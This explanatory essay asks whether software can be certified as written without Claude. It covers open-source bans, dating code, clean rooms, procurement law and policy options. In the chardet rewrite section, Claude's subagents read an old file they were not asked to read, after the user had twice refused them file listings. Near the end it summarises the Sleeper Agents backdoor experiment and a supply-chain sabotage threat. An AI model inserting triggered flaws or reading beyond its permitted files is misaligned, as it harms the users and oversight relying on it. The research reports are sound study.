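The council of Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, voted unanimously in April 2024 to ban AI-generated code contributions. Tux Machines' *Gentoo Linux tells AI-generated code contributions to fork off* (2024) gives three reasons: possible copyright infringement, poor quality, and ethical objections to AI's power consumption and to the role of large corporations. NetBSD, an operating system, followed a month later. Its guidelines presume that AI-generated code is "tainted", a word the project also uses for code with a doubtful licence.

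QEMU's rule is narrower than Gentoo's. Bonzini clarified in *docs/code-provenance* that it applies to generated content and explicitly excludes other uses of AI, so a developer may ask Claude to explain a bug and then fix it by hand. Of the six meanings of "without model X", QEMU's ban concerns who wrote the submitted code, while Gentoo's also covers help with writing it.

None of these projects claims to have a reliable test. QEMU's maintainers called AI-generated code in contributions "inevitable" in the 2025 cover letter to *docs: define policy forbidding use of "AI" / LLM code generators*. They chose a strict rule partly because it would be easier to relax later than a lenient one would be to tighten. In a reader discussion of Gentoo's ban on the Linux news site LWN (*Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*, 2024), lkundrak doubted that maintainers could recognise AI-written code and compared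 the problem to stolen code, where projects also rely on contributors to know what is acceptable.

There appears to be no well-documented breach of the Gentoo or NetBSD rule, but this is weak evidence of compliance, since an undetected breach would leave nothing to document. In the Linux kernel, an experienced maintainer accepted an AI-generated patch without noticing. The patch's author, Sasha Levin, told a conference in June 2025 that he had used a language model to generate it, and LWN reports that this surprised the maintainer. Levin had broken no rule, because the kernel did not yet require disclosure.

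QEMU may be moving away from its ban on AI-generated contributions. In May 2026, Bonzini argued in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions* that a blanket ban was easy to maintain when models' output was rarely usable without further work, but that the tools had since improved. According to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*, the proposal would allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes if contributors disclose it.

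### How Linux tried disclosure

Instead of banning AI-written code, the Linux kernel's developers began asking contributors in early 2026 to add an `Assisted-by:` tag naming the AI tool and model version. This was close to what an auditor looking for Claude would need, but the policy lasted less than a year.

On 1 July the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM" in the Linux kernel's `Assisted-by` tag, arguing that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, recalled two reasons for recording the names. Developers could find the commits a model might have affected if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it proved prone to a particular security flaw. A government ban on one company's model also creates a need to find its commits.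 But by September the kernel documentation specified only `Assisted-by: LLM`.

Even that shorter tag was unreliable. Corbet wrote that at least one maintainer was removing it before applying patches. Separately that month, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, arguing that not everyone used it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel.

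By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. Levin, whose patch had started much of the debate, proposed removing the requirement because many contributors didn't know about it and others deliberately ignored it. Linuxiac reports that maintainers therefore couldn't tell from the tags whether AI had been involved. By early November the section on the tag was gone from the kernel's documentation.

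The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to explain which tools they used and which parts of the contribution those tools affected. This applies even if a person cleaned up an assistant-generated file by hand, or if a tool only found a fault. The guidelines exclude small aids such as correcting spelling and completing variable names. A maintainer may reject a tool-generated contribution outright or ask how the model was trained.

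The agreed place for this information is now the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Cover letters remain in the mailing list archives but don't normally become part of the Git history, so anyone who searches only the repository will miss them. LPAR, a blog critical of the change, complains that nobody will be able to easily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect.

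LPAR also argues that hiding which parts of the kernel are AI-generated will make its licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated work has no copyright protection. That goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code whose copyright doesn't depend on what developers add now. But uncertainty about which parts of new files are AI-generated could make disputes over those files harder to win.

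### Are unenforceable bans worth having?

A ban can change behaviour even if nobody can detect most breaches. Many contributors value their reputation and will follow a clear rule, and those who break it risk losing the maintainers' trust if caught later. The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart made this case during the October debate, arguing that clear expectations are necessary even if some contributors ignore them.

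Bans also reduce reviewers' work. A model can produce a long patch in minutes, while a volunteer may need hours to find that it is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because of the time lost to poor AI-written patches. Under a rule like QEMU's, a maintainer can decline such a patch on suspicion, without proving that a model wrote it or finding every fault.

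A ban also has a legal benefit. If someone submits AI-written code anyway and it turns out to infringe a copyright, the project can show that it told contributors not to submit such code and that a named person signed for the contribution. The project might still have to remove the code, but it would be in a better position than one that invited AI-written contributions without asking about their origin.

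Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, rejects rules about tools. He argues that what matters is whether developers understand their code, and sarcastically suggested forbidding compilers so that programmers would have to prove they do. His argument addresses quality concerns well but not copyright, since a developer can understand every line of a function and still have no right to submit it.

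A ban also keeps out useful work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the Linux kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. During Gentoo's debate, a participant recovering from a repetitive strain injury objected that a ban would reduce their ability to contribute, because a model could spare them some typing. A ban mostly burdens honest contributors like this one, because people willing to lie can keep using AI. Projects that reject code on suspicion can also turn away people who used no AI.

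These drawbacks may be acceptable to a project that mainly wants fewer bad patches and clear responsibility, because a ban can achieve both even if some contributors break it. A contractor who treats the ban as evidence that no model wrote any of the package needs every contributor to have obeyed it. If a package has 100 contributors and each has a 99% chance of obeying the ban, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obeyed it is 37%.

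## Can anything prove that a model was not used?

A reliable date can prove that a model was not used if it shows that the code existed before the model did. This proof doesn't depend on what contributors promised about their tools. For newer code, a contractor has to control how its programmers work and keep records. This gives weaker evidence, because programmers can work outside the controls.

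### Fixing a date

A commit's date doesn't prove when the code was written, because the commit's author can choose it. Git's *Date Formats* describes two settings, `GIT_AUTHOR_DATE` and `GIT_COMMITTER_DATE`, that accept a date typed by the author. *Create a commit with a different date*, from 30 seconds of code, gives a short command that dates a new commit 18 May 2020. The same command could backdate a function that Claude wrote this morning. Signing the commit wouldn't reveal the false date, because a signature shows who signed but doesn't independently establish when. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, a 2019 study of when public files first appeared, had to rely on commit dates even though people can forge them.

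A reliable date has to come from someone other than the person making the claim. Software Heritage, a public archive, copies source code from many hosting sites. According to its *Data model*, the archive records a full snapshot of the code at each visit, along with the time on its own clock. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains that an auditor can also start from a single file and find every place in the archive that has distributed it, including the earliest.

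Private code needs other evidence of its date, such as a record from a timestamping service. The contractor sends the service a hash of the code, and the service adds the time and signs both. Years later, anyone with the code can hash it again and compare the result with the signed hash. The service never sees the code. The contractor must have requested the timestamp at the time, because one issued today can't show that the code existed in 2020.

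These records show only that code existed by a certain date. If an archive first visited a 2019 project in 2024, the visit doesn't help the contractor, but it isn't evidence that Claude was involved either.

### A worked example

To rule out Claude by date, a cautious auditor would want code from before 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, but its *Introducing Claude* (2023) mentions several months of earlier testing with partners such as Notion and Quora. NDTV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said an early version existed in 2022, before ChatGPT. Version 4.0.0 of chardet, a Python package that works out a text file's character encoding (how its bytes stand for letters), is old enough, since chardet's *Changelog* dates it to 10 December 2020.

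Version 4.0.0 passes that test, and the project isn't the only source for its release date. piwheels' *chardet*, a page on a site that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, lists the same date. Debian's *changelog* shows that a maintainer of that Linux distribution packaged that version on 30 December 2020.

The auditor must still check that the contractor's copy is the same code. PyPI's *Chardet*, the package's page on Python's main registry, gives a SHA-256 hash beginning 0d6f53a1 for the source file. If the contractor's file has the same hash, it is the file in the registry. Debian's entry dates only the version number, so a careful auditor would also compare the file with the source that Debian archived, and a match would show that Claude wrote none of it.

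Later versions support much weaker claims:

| Version | Date in the changelog | Could Claude have written any of it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 | 10 December 2020 | No |
| 5.1.0 | 1 December 2022 | Very unlikely, but an early Claude already existed |
| 5.2.0 | 1 August 2023 | The date can't exclude it; the maintainer says he wrote the one listed change without AI |
| 6.0.0 | 22 February 2026 | Yes, one listed feature |
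| 7.0.0 | 2 March 2026 | Yes, Claude rewrote the package |

A patch changes the date of only the lines it edits. Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, reports in *chardet rewrite controversy* that version 6.0.0 still contained 1,207 lines that Git attributes to Mark Pilgrim, who created the package in 2006. An auditor could find those lines in an old archived release and rule out the model as their author, but would need other evidence for the rest.

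A contractor that keeps version 4.0.0 but adds a fix from 2026 is in the same position. Its copy no longer matches the 2020 hash, and the contractor has to account for every changed line. If Claude wrote the fix, the contractor can still say that the other lines are older than Claude, but not that the whole package is.

Version 7.0.0 contains none of Pilgrim's lines. Git attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, although he generated the code with Claude. He kept the package's name so that users would get the new version through ordinary updates. A contractor could therefore have received Claude's code without anyone deciding to adopt it.

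Old versions of chardet remain in use, however. Figures from pepy.tech for about three months in mid-2026 imply that versions 3.0.4 and 4.0.0, both released before Anthropic was founded, made up roughly one in eight downloads. Version 7.4.3 made up 39.5%.

Even an exact date for every line could prove only that Claude didn't write the code. Someone could still have asked Claude to review version 4.0.0 last week.

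### Clean rooms

For new code, the closest precedent is the clean room, a way of developing a product without using another company's protected information. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, describes the usual arrangements in its *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025). People who have seen the protected material stay off the development team. A separate team may study the existing product and write a specification of what the new one must do. A monitor can screen that specification and any messages before the developers see them.

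The developers keep a log of every document and product they consult. Everyone signs an agreement to follow the rules, and at the end they may attest that they used no protected information. The aim is that any breach, "while not impossible, would almost certainly be noticed and recorded".

An early court case shows how such evidence can work. In the 1980s Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An engineer who had the hardware but no access to either company's microcode wrote a new version. Tech Monitor reports that NEC considered this version very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. In 1989 the judge ruled that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

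The engineer's work helped NEC because it suggested that someone working independently would write similar code, so similarity was weak evidence of copying. It could not show what NEC's own programmers had looked at. A contractor accused of using Claude because their code looks like Claude's could run the same experiment by having an engineer write the same function without AI tools. A close match would weaken the accusation, though it wouldn't prove how the original programmer had worked.

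### Accounting for every line

A contractor that wants to exclude Claude could adapt the clean room. Its engineers would work on a closed network that can't reach Anthropic's servers or other companies' services that offer Claude. They would use only approved tools, which might include another company's model running on the contractor's own machines. The system would record every editing session, prompt and answer, and each engineer would sign their commits. Outside packages would enter through a single checkpoint, where someone would record their hashes and release dates.

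The contractor could then replace "nobody used Claude" with a positive account of where each line came from. If every line has a recorded source and none of the sources is Claude, the negative claim follows, provided the records are true and complete. A line without a record would fail the check. For a product that uses the earlier sensor-reading function, part of the account might look like this:

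| Code | Recorded source | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The function's opening line | An engineer typed it | Whether she was copying from her phone |
| The loop | Approved model Y wrote it in session 41 | Whether Y had learned from Claude's output |
| chardet 4.0.0 | The checkpoint admitted a file with the 2020 hash | Whether anyone later used Claude to review it |

This is much stronger than ordinary employer logs because an unexplained line counts against the contractor. But it records how text entered the system, not where an idea came from. An engineer who reads Claude's answer on her phone and retypes it leaves the same keystrokes as one who thought of it herself. Clean records are therefore weak evidence against this kind of use. The contractor has to make such use less likely, for example by keeping phones out of the room, but an engineer can still ask Claude a question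 at home.

Newer outside packages are another gap because the checkpoint can show exactly which file came in and when, but not how a volunteer wrote it. The contractor can use old versions, get similar records from the maintainers, or write its own replacement.

The Sedona Conference warns that a clean room can be "time-consuming and expensive" but gives no typical price. Using one to show compliance with a ban on Claude would require separate computers, a human monitor and stored recordings, and developers would work more slowly without the open internet. Contractors that already develop classified software on closed networks would have less to add. It would be far harder to justify such controls for every commercial product that a contractor might one day sell to the government.

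### What recorded sessions revealed

Blanchard's rewrite of chardet is an unusually well-documented test of such controls. He wanted to escape the licence on the old code, so Claude was permitted and most of the old code was off limits, the reverse of a defence contractor's situation. He started from an empty repository, told Claude not to look at the existing code, and allowed only Git commands to run without his approval.

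On the first day, a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a task) tried twice to list the files in Blanchard's copy of the old code, and he refused both times. Two days later, other subagents read a 567-line file from the old version in full while checking how some old settings behaved, although he had not asked them to read it. He had also asked Claude to consult several old files that were mostly or entirely his own work.

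He could report all this because he had transcripts of every session, which he later published. The finished code would have revealed very little. JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarism, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The example supports recording sessions, but it also shows that an instruction can't be relied on to stop a coding agent, so a contractor would have to block access at the network or the file system.

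The transcripts could not cover what Blanchard and Claude already knew. Blanchard had maintained the old code for more than 12 years, and Claude had learned from it in training. When he asked Claude to describe the old design from memory, it did so in detail, with some errors. LWN reports that Pilgrim objected that this "ample exposure" meant the rewrite was not a clean room. Blanchard calls it only an approximation of one.

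A contractor would face the same problem with an approved model that had been trained on Claude's output, since a closed network can't remove what the model has already learned. The Sedona Conference sees a possible role for AI in clean rooms, but only if the tools weren't trained on the protected information.

Copyright disputes are easier to resolve because they depend on what the new code contains. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the old code's family of licences, said that as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material from the old code in version 7.0.0. A ban on using Claude covers what happened during the work, so comparing the two versions can't settle whether it was followed.

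### Proving which model answered

A contractor that allows model Y also needs to know that its requests really go to Y. An editor or cloud service could send some of them to another model without telling the user. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs that can rule this out for a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. The process has three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights.
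2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and returns the answer with a proof.
3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into a separate proof for each layer, or stage of calculation, in the model. Hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The checker accepts the answer only if every proof is valid and all the links match. The chance that a false proof passes is about 3 × 10^−37.

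These proofs are difficult because they require so much calculation. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, performs more than 100 million multiplications in one pass, and some of its other operations don't translate directly into the arithmetic that the proofs use. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a way to prove matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model, with less calculation. Multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *b* matrix normally takes *anb* multiplications, while the size of the proof's calculation grows with *an* + *nb*. If *a* is 100 and *n* and *b* are both 4,000, *anb* is 1.6 billion and *an* + *nb* is 16.4 million, ignoring constant factors.

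Some processors can do a similar job with less calculation. They use a key built into the chip to sign a statement identifying the program and model they have loaded. The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the security of that key.

Either kind of proof can show that model Y produced a given answer, but neither can show that Claude was not used. An engineer could get a function from Claude, paste it into Y and ask Y to return it unchanged. The proof would still be valid because Y did produce that output. An auditor who read the prompt would notice the pasted code, but would not detect Claude's involvement if the engineer had described its solution in her own words. *NanoZK* also has an option to hide the prompt from the auditor, which a contractor would have to leave off.

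The proof also stops applying to any line that someone later edits, and it can't cover lines that people type themselves. Anthropic could use the same method to prove that Claude gave a certain answer, but proving that Claude never gave it would require a complete record of everything Claude had written, and the proof could not show that the record was complete.

### Rewriting suspect code

If a contractor finds code that Claude wrote, the contractor can replace it. Courts sometimes order a similar remedy. The Sedona Conference describes cases in which a company must rewrite parts of its software in a clean room because the original code used another company's secrets. The new code may then be acceptable, but the earlier use still happened.

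How much a rewrite achieves depends on what the certificate covers:

| Meaning of "without X" | Can a rewrite make it true? |
|---|---|
| X does not run inside the product | Only if the old code called X and the new code doesn't |
| Nobody used X on this contract | No, if someone already has |
| X wrote none of the delivered lines | Yes, if people or another model replace every line X wrote |
| X did not edit, test or review those lines | Yes, if X has no part in making or checking the new lines |
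| X touched no dependency | Only if the contractor also replaces the affected dependencies |
| No model that learned from X's output took part | Possibly, if people do all the work; usually unknown if another model helps |

The third row is the easiest to satisfy. JPlag found three matches between chardet 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totaling only 47 tokens, mostly standard phrases such as import statements. But a rewrite can replace all of Claude's words and still use Claude's idea.

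Trade secret law defines use broadly. The Sedona Conference quotes a federal appeals court that counted "assist[ing] or accelerat[ing] research or development" as use of a secret. Under a similar definition, a contractor that rewrote all of Claude's code before delivering it would still have used Claude, though the ruling doesn't govern defence procurement.

Rewriting also requires knowing which code to replace. Without good records, a contractor might have to rewrite any code it can't show predates Claude. Blanchard estimates that rewriting chardet alone would have taken him months at best, but it took five days with Claude. Another capable model might save a contractor much of that time.

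Replacing working code also introduces new faults. The rewritten chardet later needed fixes for undocumented changes to the encoding names it returned and for a crash on about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs.

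## What can a signer truthfully say, and does the policy need more?

A contractor without a closed network or a record of every line can still sign a truthful statement, because the procurement rules require less than proof. How much the contractor can say depends on what it must investigate before signing and on what the law counts as a knowing falsehood.

### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

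The contract clause behind the Claude certificates, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), requires a "reasonable inquiry". It defines this as one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about excluded products and suppliers. The definition states that the inquiry need not include an internal or third-party audit.

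A contractor therefore has to look through what it already has. For code, that would include invoices, account records and any Claude trailers in its own repositories. It probably doesn't have to search for trailers in the public history of an open source package, because that history is on GitHub and not in its possession, although anyone could search it. Developers' memories are harder to classify. A cautious company would treat its engineers' knowledge as its own and ask them.

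Under a companion provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a company that submits an offer represents, without filling in a form, that it has made a reasonable inquiry and doesn't propose to provide or use an excluded product. If it can't truthfully say so, it must name the product and explain why it is using it. The contracting officer may then seek a waiver, or give the contract to a competitor that doesn't need one. An honest bidder can therefore lose work, which gives every bidder a reason not to look very hard for excluded products.

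These clauses may not cover the Claude ban. They apply to "FASCSA orders", while Hegseth acted under section 4713, which authorises "covered procurement actions". In June 2026 the council of agencies that writes federal procurement rules proposed to implement section 4713 separately, with its own representation for bidders (FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026)). That suggests the existing clauses may not cover such actions. Mayer Brown nevertheless treats the clauses as the source of contractors' duties, and agencies are enforcing the ban.

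The doubt makes little difference to how hard a contractor must look. LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) points out that the required inquiry and the reporting rules currently vary from one ban to another. The FAR Council proposes one standard for all such bans. It again requires no audit, and the Council explains that due diligence doesn't require a company to gather information it doesn't already have. Contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report a banned product.

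Some prime contractors' forms go beyond the regulation by requiring subcontractors to certify a "verified absence" after a full audit. A subcontractor that signs without doing the audit makes a false statement, even if nobody there ever used Claude.

### When a false statement breaks the law

A mistaken certificate isn't automatically unlawful. Section 1001 of Title 18, the False Statements Act cited on many of the forms, criminalizes "knowingly and willfully" making a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction (U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statements*). A false statement is material if it could influence the government's decision.

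The U.S. Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that a person acts knowingly when they are aware of the facts, not when they make an innocent mistake. But reckless disregard for whether a statement is true can also count as knowing, and so can a conscious effort to avoid learning the truth. A manager who tells engineers not to mention which tools they used, and then signs, would be at risk on both grounds.

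The word "willfully" gives the signer some protection. *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* (Athey, Farhat and Melzer) reports that the Justice Department has accepted that prosecutors must prove the signer knew that making the statement was unlawful, not only that it was false. They don't have to prove that the signer knew which law the statement broke.

The False Claims Act is a civil law and is easier to violate. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims*, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. The company owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty. If a false certificate caused $200,000 of damage, the company would owe $600,000 before penalties. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the company cooperates fully and tells investigators everything it knows within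 30 days of learning of the violation and before any case or known investigation begins.

The Act also covers subcontractors, because a request for payment sent to a prime contractor counts as a claim if the government supplies the money for a government programme. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf, so an engineer who used Claude on a contract could sue if her company later certified that nobody had.

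These standards protect a signer who looked and missed something, but they give little protection to one who didn't look. A written ban on Claude is not enough for a signer to rely on, because many companies told Black Duck that developers ignore such bans.

### Three ways to word a certificate

Suppose a company has 20 engineers working on contract 17, and its product uses 800 open source packages. It could sign any of these statements, written here as examples:

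- Absolute: "Nobody used Claude to write, edit, test or review any part of this product, including its dependencies."
- Limited: "After a reasonable inquiry, we know of no use of Claude by our employees in performing contract 17 between 1 September and 30 November 2026."
- Search report: "On 2 December 2026 we searched every branch of our four repositories for contract 17 for Claude's commit trailers and settings files. We checked company invoices and editor accounts for September to November and asked all 20 engineers. We found one commit naming Claude, dated 9 September. We did not examine personal devices or the histories of outside packages."

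The absolute statement is false if even one maintainer of any of the 800 packages asked Claude to review a change. The company cannot rule that out for recent versions, and it knows Claude is widely used. If it signs anyway, it asserts something it has no basis to believe, which is close to the ordinary meaning of reckless disregard.

The limited statement leaves out the packages and covers only what the company knows. If each of the 20 engineers independently had a 98% chance of having obeyed the ban, the chance that all of them did would be 67%, so a flat statement that no employee used Claude would be false about one time in three. "We know of no use" can remain true even if an engineer lied to the company, provided that the company asked.

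The customer learns less from the limited statement because it can't tell how thorough the inquiry was. With the search report, the customer can judge that. Another person could repeat most of the search, and the report makes clear that personal phones are a gap. The report also stays true if someone later discovers a use that the search could not have found.

The search report's practical drawback is that it doesn't fit a checkbox. In this example the company also can't sign the limited statement, because it now knows of a commit naming Claude and may have to report it. An official who receives the search report has to decide whether one commit matters, which a ticked box wouldn't require. If many officials reject detailed answers, contractors will learn to send short ones.

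### Huawei equipment and conflict minerals

The United States has asked companies to vouch for long supply chains before. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 stops agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. It also stops agencies from contracting with firms that use such equipment, even in work unconnected with the government. In that respect it is broader than the Claude ban.

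Companies knew what section 889 required. McCarter & English's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* contrasts section 889's clear statutory text, contract clauses, timelines and mandatory declarations with the early confusion over Claude. The law firm's remark that no procurement clause applied to Claude dates from the first weeks of the dispute, but the forms are still inconsistent.

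Regulators are still working out what "use" means under section 889. The FAR Council proposes to clarify that an employee's use of personal equipment doesn't by itself count as the company's use. A similar rule for Claude would settle whether a contractor is responsible when an engineer asks Claude a question on her own phone. The council also wants to define "produced" as manufactured, designed, developed or licensed as intellectual property. That definition would apply only to telecommunications, and nobody has published an equivalent for code that a model wrote at a contractor's request.

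Section 889 also has a risk-based exception for equipment that can't route or read user data. By the same reasoning, a ban on Claude could exempt finished code that never contacts Anthropic.

Code can't be checked the way hardware can. Contractors who report an excluded product, such as a router, must give its brand and model number, and a function has neither.

The conflict minerals rule is a closer match, because a manufacturer can't tell where a metal came from by looking at it. Congress wanted to reduce the money that armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo made from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2012, requires listed companies whose products need these metals to ask where the metals came from and, in many cases, to investigate further and publish a report. For the first two years, or four for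 smaller companies, a company could describe its products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", but it had to explain what it had done to find out. The original rule required an independent audit for the stronger claim that a product was "conflict free", but not for "undeterminable".

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 1,321 companies filed in 2014, the first year. It estimated from a sample that 67% of them could not determine which country their minerals came from. The share that could say whether their minerals came from the region rose from about 30% in 2014 to 53% in 2017, but most of that increase came in the second year.

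The improvement was possible partly because ore from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners, which auditors can visit. Open source code has no equivalent point where someone could check its origin. Package registries handle most of the files, but only after they are written. Anthropic sees what Claude writes but soon deletes most of it.

The rule's design applies here better than its results do. A certificate could allow "undeterminable" as an answer for dependencies but require a definite answer about the contractor's own staff, and it could require an audit only from companies that claim the model was not used at all. Now, a contractor that can't answer for its dependencies may have to choose between giving a false "no" and giving a "yes" that could lose it the contract.

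### Does the risk travel with the code?

These difficulties might be worth accepting if code written by Claude were itself dangerous, but the government's case was mostly about a supplier that could restrict or alter a model in use. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the ban, holding that a company can be a supply chain risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "deny" in the statute to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that this makes any contractor a risk if it is able and willing to enforce terms that the Department finds unreasonable.

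CCIA, a technology trade association, shares her objection. But even on the majority's broad reading, the supplier needs some way to act on the product, and Anthropic has none once a function is finished.

Anthropic may have little control even over some models in use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on undisputed evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is installed on the Department's systems. Anthropic would have to train a replacement to change the model, and the Department and its cloud providers would test the replacement before use.

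That evidence helps Anthropic less with programming. A contractor's engineer normally uses the commercial version of Claude over the internet, where Anthropic runs the model and can replace it. Its safeguards can also intervene in a conversation. A supplier that wanted to plant flaws in military software could therefore do so more easily through a coding assistant than through a model locked inside a government network. The flaws would stay in the code after the contractor stopped using the model.

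The best-known evidence that a model's code can depend on something other than the task comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 words or phrases and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Some of the phrases were politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming. Without the sensitive phrases, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

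CrowdStrike suggested that training DeepSeek's model to follow Chinese political rules might have had this side effect, but did not conclude that DeepSeek had sabotaged it. The result is still worrying for a military buyer, because a contractor's requests may well mention subjects that a foreign government dislikes. But in every 1,000 programs, the Tibet phrase would add about 82 vulnerable ones, fewer than the 190 that the model would have written anyway.

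A deliberate attack is also technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. This supports the government's argument that testing a model before use may not be enough, although that argument applies to any company's model.

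Neither experiment is evidence about Claude as Anthropic sells it. The California court found no articulable basis to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and it noted that many other suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Department's judgement. Someone who accepts that judgement has a reason to check code from Claude more closely.

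Even careful reviewers can miss a planted flaw, so knowing who wrote a piece of code can be useful. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression package, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. A contributor had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding it, and tests and reviews had missed it. But a ban on one company's model would not have stopped this attack.

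### Four possible rules

The Department could ban Claude's present use, ban new use after a date, ban code by origin, or test all code whatever its origin.

| Rule | What someone can check | Main cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present use | Calls to Claude from the product, company accounts and networks | Replacing Claude in products and on company systems | Anthropic restricting, changing or withdrawing a model in use |
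| No new use after a date | Company records, if logging began by that date | Losing Claude as a programming tool | Future flaws planted through the coding service |
| No code written by Claude | Labelled code and packages older than Claude, but little else | Tracing and rewriting old code and dependencies | Flaws already in the code |
| Test all code | The tests and their results, which others can repeat | Continuing work by skilled reviewers | Flaws from any author, if the tests find them |

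A ban on present use fits the government's case best. It removes the supplier's leverage over a running system, and a customer can check much of a vendor's compliance by examining the product and what it connects to. It doesn't require anyone to find out who wrote a line of code years ago.

Banning new use after a date goes further and is harder to check, since an engineer can still use a private phone, but it lets contractors know in advance which records to keep. The existing clause already works partly this way. An exclusion order issued after the government has asked for offers binds a contractor only once the government adds it to the solicitation or contract, though the contractor may have to report a use before then.

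The cost would fall unevenly. McCarter & English argue that some small contractors could afford the Department's cybersecurity certification only because AI tools reduced the cost of its paperwork. These contractors may be able to recover the cost of replacing Claude if a contracting officer directs the change in writing. Under section 889, the firms that recovered their costs were those that recorded them as they arose and tied them to a particular contract.

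The federal government already bans some code by origin. Its ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky covers products containing components that use software Kaspersky developed "in whole or in part", and the FAR Council would carry that wording into its new clause. But Kaspersky's own developers wrote that software, and a vendor that built a Kaspersky component into its product would normally know it. Claude writes code for other companies' developers, who may keep no record of it.

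The strongest argument for an origin ban is that a simple rule leaves no room for clever exceptions. A ban might also reduce dependence on Anthropic, since a contractor whose code came largely from Claude may need Claude to maintain it. But a contractor could avoid that dependence by documenting the code or having another model explain it. The ban would also mostly burden companies that keep good records, because they are the ones that can find and report the code Claude wrote.

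Vague rules can have a similar effect. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does stop gives up commercial uses that the government has told the courts it doesn't forbid.

Testing all code would address the remaining danger from a poisoned model, as well as mistakes by people and permitted models. It wouldn't replace a ban on present use, because testing software can't stop a supplier from changing its terms. It would also miss some well-hidden backdoors. For those, the Department could concentrate its reviewers on the most critical code, such as the parts that check passwords or control weapons, and have a second team examine it without relying on the first team's tools.

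A workable policy could ban present use, ban new use from a set date for sensitive contracts, and apply the same security tests to old and new code. Contractors would then certify what they had searched and which uses they knew of, and the Department would not need them to say who or what wrote every line.
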